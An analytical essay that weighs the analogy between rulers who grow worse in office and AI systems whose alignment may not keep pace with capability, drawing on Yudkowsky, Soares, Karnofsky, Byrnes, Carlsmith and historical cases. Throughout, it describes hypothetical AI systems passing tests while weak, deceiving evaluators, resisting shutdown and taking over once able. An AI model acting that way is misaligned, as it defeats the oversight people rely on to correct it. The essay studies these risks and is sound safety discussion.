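# Rulers who grow worse in office as an analogy for AI values under growing capability

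## The claim about AI and the pattern in rulers

Ruler drift is the worsening of a ruler's conduct towards subjects over time in office. It often seems to follow a change in the ruler's position. At first the ruler needs generals, allies, voters or foreign lenders, and later the ruler's power is secure, with little risk of removal or punishment. If a ruler's good conduct can lapse once the ruler no longer needs anyone, perhaps an AI system's can too. Developers train and test AI systems while people can still correct them or switch them off, and each generation of systems can do more than the last. The comparison bears on a dispute among AI researchers since 2022 over whether the good behaviour of AI systems will keep pace with their abilities.

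### Capability, alignment and generalisation

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Alignment is how closely a system's goals and conduct match what its makers intended. Either one generalises when it carries over from training to new situations. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a finite set of texts and graded exercises, and users then give it problems that appeared in neither. Its capability has generalised when it solves an unfamiliar type of equation, and its alignment has generalised when it refuses an unfamiliar request for help with a fraud, as its makers would wish.

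Capability and alignment overlap. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. The programmers intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to their intention. The distinction matters when a program "wins" by overwriting the file that records the position. Unlike losing through bad calculation, this failure takes skill and gets worse as the program becomes more skilled.

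### The asymmetry claim

The asymmetry claim is that, as an AI's capability grows, its competence carries over to new situations but its alignment does not. This is usually shortened to "capabilities generalise further than alignment". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI, introduced the claim in two 2022 essays.

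MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as able as people across most kinds of work, would kill everyone. He argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs more reliably than its unintended goals. In his account, a false belief leads to failed predictions, and training then adjusts the system. False beliefs therefore tend to disappear, and quite different training histories lead to much the same methods of reasoning. Training has no comparable check on goals, because many different goals produce the same behaviour in the cases it covers, and nothing in those cases distinguishes the goal the makers wanted from the others.

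Another argument in the essay is closer to the case of rulers. Developers cannot let a system attempt lethal acts and penalize it afterwards, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do great harm. Any alignment it acquires under those safe conditions must then hold under dangerous ones. Greater intelligence also gives the system new options, the most serious of which is to overpower the people in charge. Yudkowsky argues that a system seriously considers that option only when it expects to succeed, and that tests in a toy setting give little assurance about what it will do then.

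Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares illustrates the same idea with a scenario in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). An imaginary company called OpenMind trains its AI in video games and simulated worlds. It successfully teaches the system to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then the system starts to work far outside its training environments, in fields that allow it to reshape the world. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", a phrase common enough to have its own Alignment Forum entry, *Sharp Left Turn*. In the scenario, the training that kept the system's beliefs accurate still works after the turn, but the training to accept shutdown does not.

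Soares explains the difference by comparing accurate and useful thinking to a well that improving systems tend to slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think this way because one simple logical structure underlies them all. This doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve, and no similar well draws its goals towards what humans want. The system's improvement also strains any restraints its makers have added. For example, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a trained acceptance of shutdown conflicts with most goals it might have.

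Both men take their main example from evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who spread their genes, and so produced drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served this end at the time. People later understood enough to pursue the spread of their genes deliberately, but they invented contraception and went to the Moon instead.

The claim is hard to test. Soares said in advance that he would not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He also conceded that people who doubt the sharp left turn will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early warning he expects has already arrived. He did say that some things could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. But if the good behaviour of weaker systems is such weak evidence, support for the claim has to come from theory or from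 cases where some other kind of agent became able to do more. Evolution is one such case. Rulers might provide others, with the advantage that historians can follow a single ruler from the years of dependence into the years of power.

### The contrary claim

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). An aside in a technical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback prompted the essay. In this method, developers adjust a language model according to people's ratings of its answers. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and a policy produces the answers. The aside was a conjecture that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. Millidge took this as a hint that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and so that the ability to recognise good outcomes should generalise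 further than the ability to achieve them.

Several observations support this. Reward models are often small additions to a large model, and they work well even though developers put little serious effort into training them. Language models' judgements about whether a situation is ethical are not obviously worse than people's. A system that judges outcomes can be cautious simply by treating those it is unsure about as bad, whereas a system that acts in an uncertain world has to explore. Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one. People also criticise results far more readily than they produce them, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it.

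Millidge does not regard the problem as solved. Somebody still has to choose which values to instil, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil them in a system that combines planning with trained habit. A policy that optimises directly against a reward model can also find and exploit the reward model's errors, particularly when the policy is much larger than that model, as it typically is.

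Most of Millidge's evidence concerns knowledge of what people value, but *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* denies that the main obstacle is that an AI misunderstands what its supervisors want. It argues that neural network training favours simple solutions, and that this preference helps "acting smart" to generalise more than it helps acting in line with human values. Similarly, a president who orders a massacre usually knows that the victims want to live. Millidge gives good grounds for expecting capable AI systems to understand human values, but much weaker grounds for expecting them to act on that understanding after their situation has changed.

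### What the two sides mean

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He thinks both sides are partly right. He agrees with the optimists that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. For example, he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI with a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient could likewise apply that motivation to things nobody yet knows how to do, and it could ask when in doubt.

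The pessimists doubt that the motivation will be robust, and Byrnes traces their worry to what he calls autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new information. They would generate ideas, keep the ones that hold together, and build on those. An AI that ran the same loop by itself would keep changing its ideas and options, and would move further and further from the conditions in which its makers had trained and tested it. Facts and logic would continue to correct its beliefs but not its values.

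So the two claims may describe different arrangements. The optimistic argument looks sound if people take part in each turn of the loop, because they can say what they think of each new option, but the pessimistic argument has more force if the AI runs for a long time on its own. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available systems did not yet run the full loop to any significant degree, because people still did the selecting and accumulating. He expected that to change, and he leaned towards pessimism without claiming to be sure.

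Byrnes also thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to teach much in detail, and he accepts it only as proof that such a thing can happen. He instead imagines a designer, Ev, who gives humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in the Africa of the time, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have all the same drives, but they have found ways of satisfying them that Ev never considered. Byrnes thinks testing before release would not have prevented the surprise, because the relevant comparison is with how a person's goals and values may change over decades, and a test observes something closer to a person answering a single question. The careers of long-serving rulers do last decades, and some of these rulers stop being supervised along the way.

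### Two rulers

Robert Mugabe became prime minister of Zimbabwe in April 1980, after a guerrilla war against white minority rule. Many white Zimbabweans expected reprisals, but Mugabe spoke of reconciliation. He asked the white general Peter Walls to oversee merging the rival armies, and gave cabinet posts to white politicians and to Joshua Nkomo, his chief rival in the liberation movement. He had reasons to be accommodating. The independence constitution restricted the seizure of land for ten years, white farmers earned much of the country's foreign currency, and thousands of former guerrillas were loyal to Nkomo.

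In February 1982 Mugabe's government accused Nkomo of plotting a coup and dismissed him. From January 1983 an army unit called the Fifth Brigade killed civilians in Matabeleland, where Nkomo had his support. Estimates of the dead go as high as 20,000. The campaign ended in 1987, when Nkomo's party agreed to merge with the ruling one. At the end of that year Mugabe became president with enlarged powers. In 2008, when he was in danger of losing a presidential election, his government set out to punish people it suspected of voting for the opposition. The army forced him out in November 2017, when he was 93.

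The dates complicate the reading of Mugabe's rule as ruler drift. The worst killings began less than three years after independence, well before his power was secure. North Korean instructors trained the Fifth Brigade under an agreement that Mugabe had made in October 1980, when the policy of reconciliation was six months old. The agreement does not prove that he already meant to use the brigade in Matabeleland, but it came so early in his rule that it is hard to believe long enjoyment of power turned a well-meaning leader into a brutal one.

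When a ruler grows worse in office, power may have changed what the ruler cares about, or it may have changed only what the ruler can get away with. Mugabe's early years in power fit the second explanation better, though fear may also have played a part, since armed dissidents were active in Matabeleland and kidnapped six foreign tourists there in July 1982. Either way, his conduct in 1980 misled observers. Britain gave him an honorary knighthood in 1994, years after the massacres, and withdrew it only in 2008.

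Jerry Rawlings of Ghana improved over his years in power. He was a flight lieutenant on trial for mutiny when soldiers freed him in June 1979 and made him head of a military government. Within weeks, firing squads had executed eight senior officers, three of them former heads of state. Rawlings handed over to an elected president that September, overthrew him on 31 December 1981, and ruled through the 1980s without elections. In 1992 Ghana adopted a new constitution and Rawlings won a presidential election, though the opposition disputed the result. He won again in 1996. When his party's candidate lost the election to succeed him, Rawlings accepted the result and left office in January 2001, at the end of the two terms the constitution allowed.

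Rawlings ruled Ghana almost continuously for nineteen years without growing worse, which is evidence against a simple link between time in office and bad conduct. It is weaker evidence against a link between secure power and bad conduct, because Rawlings came to depend more on others over time. His government relied on foreign lenders from 1983, and both donors and Ghanaians pressed for elections. He may have mellowed, or harshness may have become riskier for him. Similarly, Mugabe may have become harsher by nature, or harshness may have become less risky for him. The two careers were chosen because they contrast, so they cannot show how common it is for rulers to grow worse in office.

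### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy takes two cases that are alike in known respects and concludes that a further feature observed in one (the source) is also present in the other (the target). Kenny Easwaran notes in a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People tend to use them in fields they do not understand well enough for stronger arguments, such as the future conduct of AI systems.

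The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns in 1966. For rulers and AI the columns would look roughly like this:

| | Source: a ruler | Target: an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early position | Others can remove or punish the ruler | People can correct the system or switch it off |
| Early conduct | Acceptable | Acceptable in most tests and everyday use |
| Change | The ruler gains secure power | The system gains capability |
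| Later conduct | Worse, in some cases | Worse, by inference |

The strength of an analogy depends on how, within each case, the shared features are connected to the feature we infer. The number of shared features is a poor guide. Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do.

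Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must not lack any essential property of the source. The third requirement explains why physicists had to give up the analogy between heat and a fluid when they found that heat is not conserved, since conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Bartha considers the requirements sound in spirit but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it attracted electricity in his laboratory. He based this on a dozen resemblances between lightning and electricity, but knew of no cause linking those resemblances to the effect of points.

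Bartha's own account keeps two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the result, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. Under the second condition, a disanalogy is critical when it removes something the connection depends on.

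How far the analogy with rulers applies to AI therefore depends on why rulers' conduct gets worse. The cause might be an evolved human drive for dominance, or fear, flattery and old age, or the ruler's new freedom to do what he always wanted. AI systems don't have ageing bodies, which is a critical difference if ageing explains the drift but hardly matters if impunity does. The cause also determines how much it matters that power is a position among other people, while capability is a property of the system itself.

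An analogy is also more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, according to a standard guideline in Bartha's entry. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life, since they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. Susan Stebbing later found his argument "suggestive" because it concluded so little. John Stuart Mill gave it little weight because so much about the planets was unknown. Both reactions also apply to the comparison of rulers with AI, so it is worth separating three conclusions that one might draw from it.

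### Three claims of different strength

The possibility claim is that an agent that behaves well while constrained can do serious harm once it has power, regardless of how often this happens. One clear case is enough to establish this for human beings, and Mugabe is such a case whether or not his goals ever changed. The claim holds for AI if nothing about AI systems rules out the same change in behavior.

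The testing claim is that good conduct under constraint is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with power. It holds to the extent that constraint makes agents with good goals and agents with bad goals behave alike, as when King Lear asks his daughters how much they love him while he still has a kingdom to give away. Mugabe's cabinet of 1980 was a poor guide to his conduct in 1983. The executions of 1979 were an equally poor guide to how Rawlings would leave office, but he was under little constraint at the time, so his case shows only that early conduct can mislead in either direction. Applying the testing claim to AI requires showing that constraints affect the behaviour of AI systems in a comparable way.

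The asymmetry claim needs the most support, because it predicts a direction and has two parts, that competence carries over and that alignment does not. A ruler whose conduct worsens is at best an example of the second part, since secure power need not make anyone more competent. On the fixed-goals reading, it is doubtful that he is an example of even that. If he never cared about his subjects, he had no good values that could fail to carry over and behaved well only as long as he needed to.

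## The case for the analogy

Lord Acton's adage that power tends to corrupt, and that absolute power corrupts absolutely, comes up in *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents*, an online discussion thread. The original poster asked readers whether they would end up damaging humanity if someone copied their minds into a computer and let them improve themselves. One commenter brought up the "treacherous turn", AI researchers' term for when a system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it can get away with it. On this reading, Acton's adage means that treacherous turns are common among humans. People claim good intentions while they are weak, perhaps sincerely, and abuse power when they get it. The commenter added that an adage can exist without being universally true.

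Few writers on AI argue from rulers as directly as this. The better-known arguments are neighbours of it, and concern heirs, job applicants or hired soldiers. Put in its strongest form, the argument from rulers runs as follows:

1. An agent's conduct takes shape while it depends on others, who can reward, punish or replace it.
2. Power ends that dependence.
3. The agent then has choices it never had before, including the choice to act against the people it used to depend on.
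4. Nobody has seen what it does with such choices, so nobody has had the chance to correct it.
5. An AI system that outgrows human oversight is in the same position, so its good conduct under oversight says little about its conduct afterwards.

Depending on others can shape how someone behaves, through habit or calculation. A politician who insults his allies loses them, so he may learn to be considerate or only to seem so. Developers likewise adjust an AI system when it behaves badly and discard versions that do worse than others. The argument works in either case. It also holds whether or not power changes a ruler's goals, since even a sincere revolutionary has no experience of ruling unchecked.

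These steps support the testing claim, but they do not show that conduct will get worse. Showing that requires a further premise, such as that most of what an agent might want to do once it is free would be bad for everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this of AI because so many different goals fit the same training. A corresponding premise about rulers would have to be based on human nature or on what it takes to hold office.

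The comparison with AI is also open to challenge. The writer of another reply in the thread argued that much of the difficulty of aligning AI comes from the specifics of how people build it, especially searching for whatever behaves well in tests. The writer doubted that the arguments for concern carry over to human institutions, which tend to be weak when they act against the shared interests of their members.

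### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known related argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). His "King Lear problem" is that we can't easily tell how people will treat us when they have power over us by watching how they behave when they don't. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives up his throne and divides the kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him. Goneril and Regan flatter him, receive the kingdom, and show their contempt as soon as he is out of power. The AI corresponds to the daughters and humanity to Lear, so the comparison is more about choosing an heir than about a ruler who grows worse in office.

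Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. Manufacturers crash test cars, drivers try them out where there is little traffic, and a fault the tests miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. The tests resemble ordinary driving closely enough to be informative.

He contrasts two situations for AI. During development and testing, people decide which systems to modify, shut down or release. Later, large numbers of systems may be working throughout the economy with a lot of autonomy, and they may have opportunities to defeat humanity so thoroughly that people never make those decisions again. A system with an ambitious aim, or one that aims only to avoid being shut down, might calculate that behaving well in every test is the best way to achieve it. Once the system had a real opportunity to take over, doing so would serve the same aim. If the system can tell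 the two situations apart, its behaviour may change systematically between them.

Distributional shift is a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is later used in, as when a driving system trained in sunshine has to drive in snow. Karnofsky considers the King Lear problem arguably the most inconvenient shift possible, because gaining the ability to defeat humanity may itself cause the system to start misbehaving.

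Karnofsky's industrial example is Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators could uncover this because they had independent road tests and could understand the device that misled the laboratory tests. Neither method is readily available for the King Lear problem. A car with a dirty exhaust does limited harm during a road test, but nobody can responsibly give an AI a real chance to overpower humanity to see what it does. Researchers also cannot yet read most of what happens inside a neural network, whereas an engineer can find a cheat in a car's software. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen cheated deliberately, while an AI could acquire the same pattern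 without anyone intending it.

The essay treats plain deception as a separate problem, named after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. If researchers alter a system's training and then catch fewer deceptions, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. Karnofsky thinks even the last could be useful, because frequent audits would then keep the system honest in many real situations. But it would stay honest only as long as the audits could catch it. A ruler who behaves well because parliament or the army can remove him is in the same position.

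Lear's test was also flawed. Cordelia, the daughter who loved him, refused to compete in flattery, and he disinherited her. The daughters could easily declare love they did not feel, so the test favoured those most willing to lie. Karnofsky borrows a similar case from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser and cannot check references, so must rely on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who want to please in the short run, and some are "schemers" who want the money and power. All three types have reason to do well in the trial.

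In both stories, someone deserves to be trusted, but the person choosing cannot tell who. The stories support the testing claim well but don't show how many candidates are schemers.

Karnofsky suggests two lines of research that might help. If researchers could be confident that a system never deceives, they could ask it whether it would disempower humans given the opportunity. They could also simulate such opportunities during training and penalize the system for taking them.

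### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think simulated opportunities would settle the matter. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes up the point from *AGI Ruin* that alignment acquired under safe conditions must hold under dangerous ones. The supplement divides AI development into the periods before and after the moment when a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to.

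The supplement itself uses a ruler as an example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his position. The townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or deny him the real job. As mock dictator, he cannot order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election, so the trial tells you little about whether he would do so if he could.

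Developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing that it could seize power, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this trains a system dumb enough to be fooled. Being told that you have a weapon is also noticeably different from building one and understanding it in detail. Even if the method works on such systems, it hasn't been tested on an AI that could actually seize power.

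A more sophisticated plan would be to read the system's internal states. With a good enough theory of how it thinks, researchers could build a simulation that puts it in nearly the same state as a real opportunity would. But the plan depends on that theory, which nobody has tested on a system facing a real opportunity. The system's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, or it may build successors that work differently inside. Having several superintelligences police each other has the same problem, because it too would have to work the first time.

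The supplement uses Newton's mechanics to show how misleading a long record of success can be. The theory made excellent predictions in many domains, and the signs that it was incomplete were small, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. In the supplement's example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Newtonian scientists would have had a great deal of evidence that they were ready, but they would have failed because the theory breaks down at the speeds the trip requires.

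The before-and-after argument shows that some uncertainty will remain however much testing developers do, but not what a system will do once it has the option. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers who can't test their work in the environment where it will operate, such as the designers of space probes, occasionally succeed on the first try when they understand their work well enough. They are pessimistic because they also judge that AI researchers have nothing like that understanding.

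The division may also be less sharp in practice than in the example. Bob could govern a province before he governed the country, and his conduct there would be better evidence than his conduct in the town. But a provincial governor still answers to the capital, so only the last promotion would let Bob rule without answering to anyone. A series of trials would probably expose someone who abuses every office he is given, but would be much less likely to expose someone patient enough to wait for that promotion.

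### Human values with total power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) whether the usual worries about AI also apply to people. Yudkowsky has argued that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith replies that human values may not be enough, since some people's values would presumably steer the future badly too, and he gives Stalin as an example.

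His concern extends well beyond tyrants. Two sets of values can agree about every familiar case and still recommend very different worlds to someone with the power to pursue them to the limit. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, you can take either the Red Line or the Green Line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they disagree radically about what an ideal universe would look like. Rulers with limited power mostly deal with familiar cases, but total power would take them beyond these.

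Yudkowsky is pessimistic about AI because he thinks the world corrects false beliefs but lets goals drift. Carlsmith also applies this reasoning to people, and asks which part of it doesn't apply to a person who reflects on his values while nobody can correct him. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, so they start much closer to one another than an AI does to any of them, but nobody has shown that this is close enough.

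Carlsmith thinks a great many humans with such power would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. He concludes from the comparison that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. People have always had different values, and they manage to live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what each would do as dictator. He adds that dispersed power is not enough by itself. If agents who are indifferent to your welfare hold nearly all the power, you can expect to be treated poorly no matter how many of them there are.

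A comment under the essay objects to a stronger claim, that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for those already here. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive, which seems wrong. This is a good objection to a general fear of minds unlike our own, but a weaker one to the fear that rulers illustrate, of a single agent that nobody can restrain.

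In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai worries that even an AI that does what its users want could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. This problem resembles the asymmetry claim more closely than the King Lear problem does, because it involves ability growing faster than values develop.

Neither Dai nor Carlsmith offers independent evidence from human history. Dai starts from the fact that machine-learning systems tend to go wrong in unfamiliar situations and suggests that human values may do the same. Carlsmith takes arguments first made about AI and applies them to people. Using their conclusions about people to support the original claims about AI would therefore be circular.

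Carlsmith's question suggests a simple argument for caution. If we wouldn't trust most people with total power, although they share our biology and much of our upbringing, we have even less reason to trust an AI that shares neither. The argument assumes that the danger comes from differences in values. If it comes instead from something in human biology, such as a drive to dominate, an AI might be safer for lacking it.

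### Precedents from history

Other writers argue from many historical cases. An essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from an AI, describes thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and gives precedents for each, from Cortés in Mexico to cuckoos that lay eggs in other birds' nests. The precedents most relevant to this analogy are armies that turned on the rulers who employed them, where the AI again corresponds to the subordinate.

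Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect the Roman emperor. Its officers later realised that no emperor could rule without them. They imposed Claudius on the Senate, murdered Pertinax when he tried to discipline them, and then auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus. The Ottoman sultans worked harder to secure the loyalty of their Janissaries. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks, so that the boys would owe everything to the court. This produced a disciplined infantry for generations. Over time, however, the corps acquired wealth and local ties in Istanbul, killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked the modernisation of the army. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

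The Janissaries fit the stepwise argument well. The sultans deliberately made them dependent, that dependence weakened, and they revolted despite having been raised to be loyal. But generations separate the loyal corps from the mutinous one, so the corps could have changed without any individual soldier changing.

The 2026 essay has no clear case of a ruler whose values drifted in office. It notes that revolutionaries who promised justice or land reform soon began seizing the army, the police and the courts, but it attributes this to power being useful for almost any goal. Most of its examples of drifting values are institutions that outlived their founders. The Franciscan order began with a vow of radical poverty and became entangled in property within a few generations, partly because it promoted friars who were good at dealing with donors and bishops. This selection effect could have occurred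 without any friar changing his mind. The passage on leaders' personal failings is about drink and drugs, as when Alexander the Great killed his officer Cleitus in a drunken quarrel.

Lists like this show that something can happen, and how. They are poor guides to how often it happens, because they include only cases that ended badly and leave out the palace guards who served loyally for centuries. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly argues that stories convey concrete risks well but predict the future badly, because most are too specific to be probable and their chains of cause and effect are too short and simple.

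### Rulers who did not grow worse

An obvious objection to the analogy is that many rulers did not get worse. George Washington gave up command of the army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms in 1797. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Why Does Power Corrupt* asks whether anyone seriously offered Washington a crown. If nobody did, he turned down less than is often believed. The emperor Augustus is a harder case for the analogy because he was at his worst when his power was least secure. As a young man competing for power, he helped draw up the lists of 43 BC that condemned hundreds of prominent Romans to death. After defeating his last rival, he ruled much more mildly for more than four decades.

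Such cases do not weaken the possibility claim, since Mugabe's case is enough to establish it for human beings. They do not weaken the testing claim either, as long as the rulers who will get worse look the same beforehand as those who won't.

Any claim about what usually happens is much weaker as a result. To support such a claim, historians would have to study everyone who gained secure power, including the unremarkable rulers who rarely appear in arguments about tyranny. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a possibility is enough, because nobody could correct the mistake after an AI had won. The inability to correct it is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

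Even a full count would be hard to apply to AI because, as a reply in the discussion of Acton's adage pointed out, people in power are not a random sample. Many had to betray others repeatedly to reach the top, so the adage may largely mean that selecting for bad traits produces bad people. Rulers may also have to keep defending their power against enemies. A ruler who ignores enough small threats will eventually fall to one of them, which encourages him to attack first. The writer of the reply knew of no sample of people who had gained power without fighting for it and felt safe in keeping it.

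That missing sample would be the most useful for judging an AI that gained its position because people handed it more and more of their work. Hereditary monarchs come closest, since they inherited their thrones, but many had good reason to fear their brothers, cousins and generals.

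## The view that evolved human drives explain the drift

Rulers may grow worse because humans inherit a desire for power that stays dormant until they have some. Yudkowsky gave this explanation in *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, an October 2008 essay written fourteen years before *AGI Ruin*. Because he attributed the drift to human ancestry, he concluded that a well-designed AI would be free of it.

### The sincere revolutionary

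Yudkowsky's explanation starts with reproduction in a small tribe. A chief who uses his position to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat will tend to leave more descendants than one who does neither, so any inherited disposition to use power this way should spread. But a man who openly asks to be chief to have more wives won't find many supporters. He could lie about his reasons, but people are imperfect liars.

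A man who sincerely wants to help the tribe and believes the present chiefs are corrupt won't give himself away, because he is hiding nothing. Suppose he is also disposed, without knowing it, to enjoy power once he gets it. He will win support as an honest reformer, then enjoy his power and try to keep it. He will think that he deserves some reward for his efforts and that his children deserve help. Natural selection could therefore favour people who mean well while they seek power but behave badly once they have it, and each generation of reformers would come to resemble the rulers it overthrew.

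Nobody in this story has a secret plan, even an unconscious one. Yudkowsky relies here on a distinction he explains in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* and credits to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, as a taste for sugar and fat did fifty thousand years ago, when both were scarce. People act on these traits without aiming to reproduce. Someone whose aim was to spread his genes would never eat a cookie unless he was starving. Similarly, a ruler can enjoy power without wanting more descendants.

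Yudkowsky accepts that some readers will call this a just-so story, but he offers some evidence from his own life. A reporter had written a hostile article about him, and while drafting his own account he realised that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone challenging him. The thought gave him a surge of pleasure, which he recognised and resisted until it passed a few minutes later. This is thin evidence, since a wish for revenge would explain the pleasure equally well. He concluded from the episode that people whom power corrupts are not "evil mutants" and that people can resist the temptation.

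This is a version of the changed-goals reading, the view that holding power alters what a ruler cares about. It also makes the testing claim unusually strong, because a good enough lie detector would have exposed Goneril and Regan, who lied to Lear, but not the sincere revolutionary. Karnofsky suggested asking a reliably honest AI whether it would disempower humans if it could. That would not work on an agent like the revolutionary, who would sincerely promise to behave well.

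### Why an AI would not bleed

Yudkowsky drew conclusions from this the next day in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning brains that make seizing power look righteous whether or not it is. A man's feeling that the tribe would be better off with him in charge is therefore poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky proposes a flat rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so really would benefit it.

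Minds without the bias would not need the rule. Yudkowsky also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. Without a rule telling them to help themselves anyway, they might stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

He says that a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI with goals that are good for humanity, would no more be corrupted by power than it would start to bleed red blood. He argues that the human tendency to be corrupted by power depends on specific brain circuits, which exist because of our genes, and that nothing would make it appear spontaneously in a computer program.

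So a leading advocate of the asymmetry claim rejected this mechanism for AI. His later pessimism is consistent with that, because in 2008 he was describing a system whose makers had given it good goals, whereas in *AGI Ruin* he argues that developers will probably fail to do this. The AI he fears has the wrong goals before it gains any power, so it is more like Goneril than the sincere revolutionary. If his account of rulers is correct, they are poor evidence about AI, because no AI descends from ancestors who left more children by abusing power. That makes the disanalogy critical in Bartha's sense.

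Commenters on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* challenged this view. One asked whether corruption comes from our species' particular history or from general facts about competition, which would apply equally to competing AIs. Another replied that an AI would not need an ingrained habit, because it could work out that an act was useful, do it, and then stop. But he agreed that such reasoning might lead an AI to do things people wouldn't want. Someone else objected that corrupted humans would be writing the AI's program. The reply was that programmers are unlikely to add this bias deliberately, though they might add something vaguely similar by accident.

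### How well the story fits the evidence

This explanation requires that power once led to having more children, and studies of small-scale societies partly support this. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, men who can win fights have more children within marriage than other men of the same age. Men with prestige, the respect that comes from skill or character, also have more, and fewer of their children die. Both kinds of men have more affairs. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers of the Congo Basin, men with more than one wife have more living children than other men of the same age. Men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives.

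These findings suggest that status helps men reproduce, but not that abusing it does. Tsimane men gain prestige by leading, speaking well and hunting, and other people do not give high-status men more food than they give their peers. The strongest link between status and reproduction seems to be that high-status men marry women who start having children earlier, and this holds for men with prestige but not for men who are merely dominant. A disposition to be useful and well liked would explain these results at least as well as a disposition to exploit followers.

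Yudkowsky himself raised the more serious objection that hunter-gatherer bands resist anyone who tries to rise too far above the rest. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, contrasts it with the usual pattern in primate groups with several males, where one male becomes the alpha by beating the others one-on-one and tends to father the most offspring. Mobile hunter-gatherers have no such male. Coalitions of men restrain a would-be despot, and kill him if milder measures fail. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* lists men who tried to monopolise reproductive opportunities among the targets of these coalitions. The conduct that supposedly left more descendants may therefore have got some men killed.

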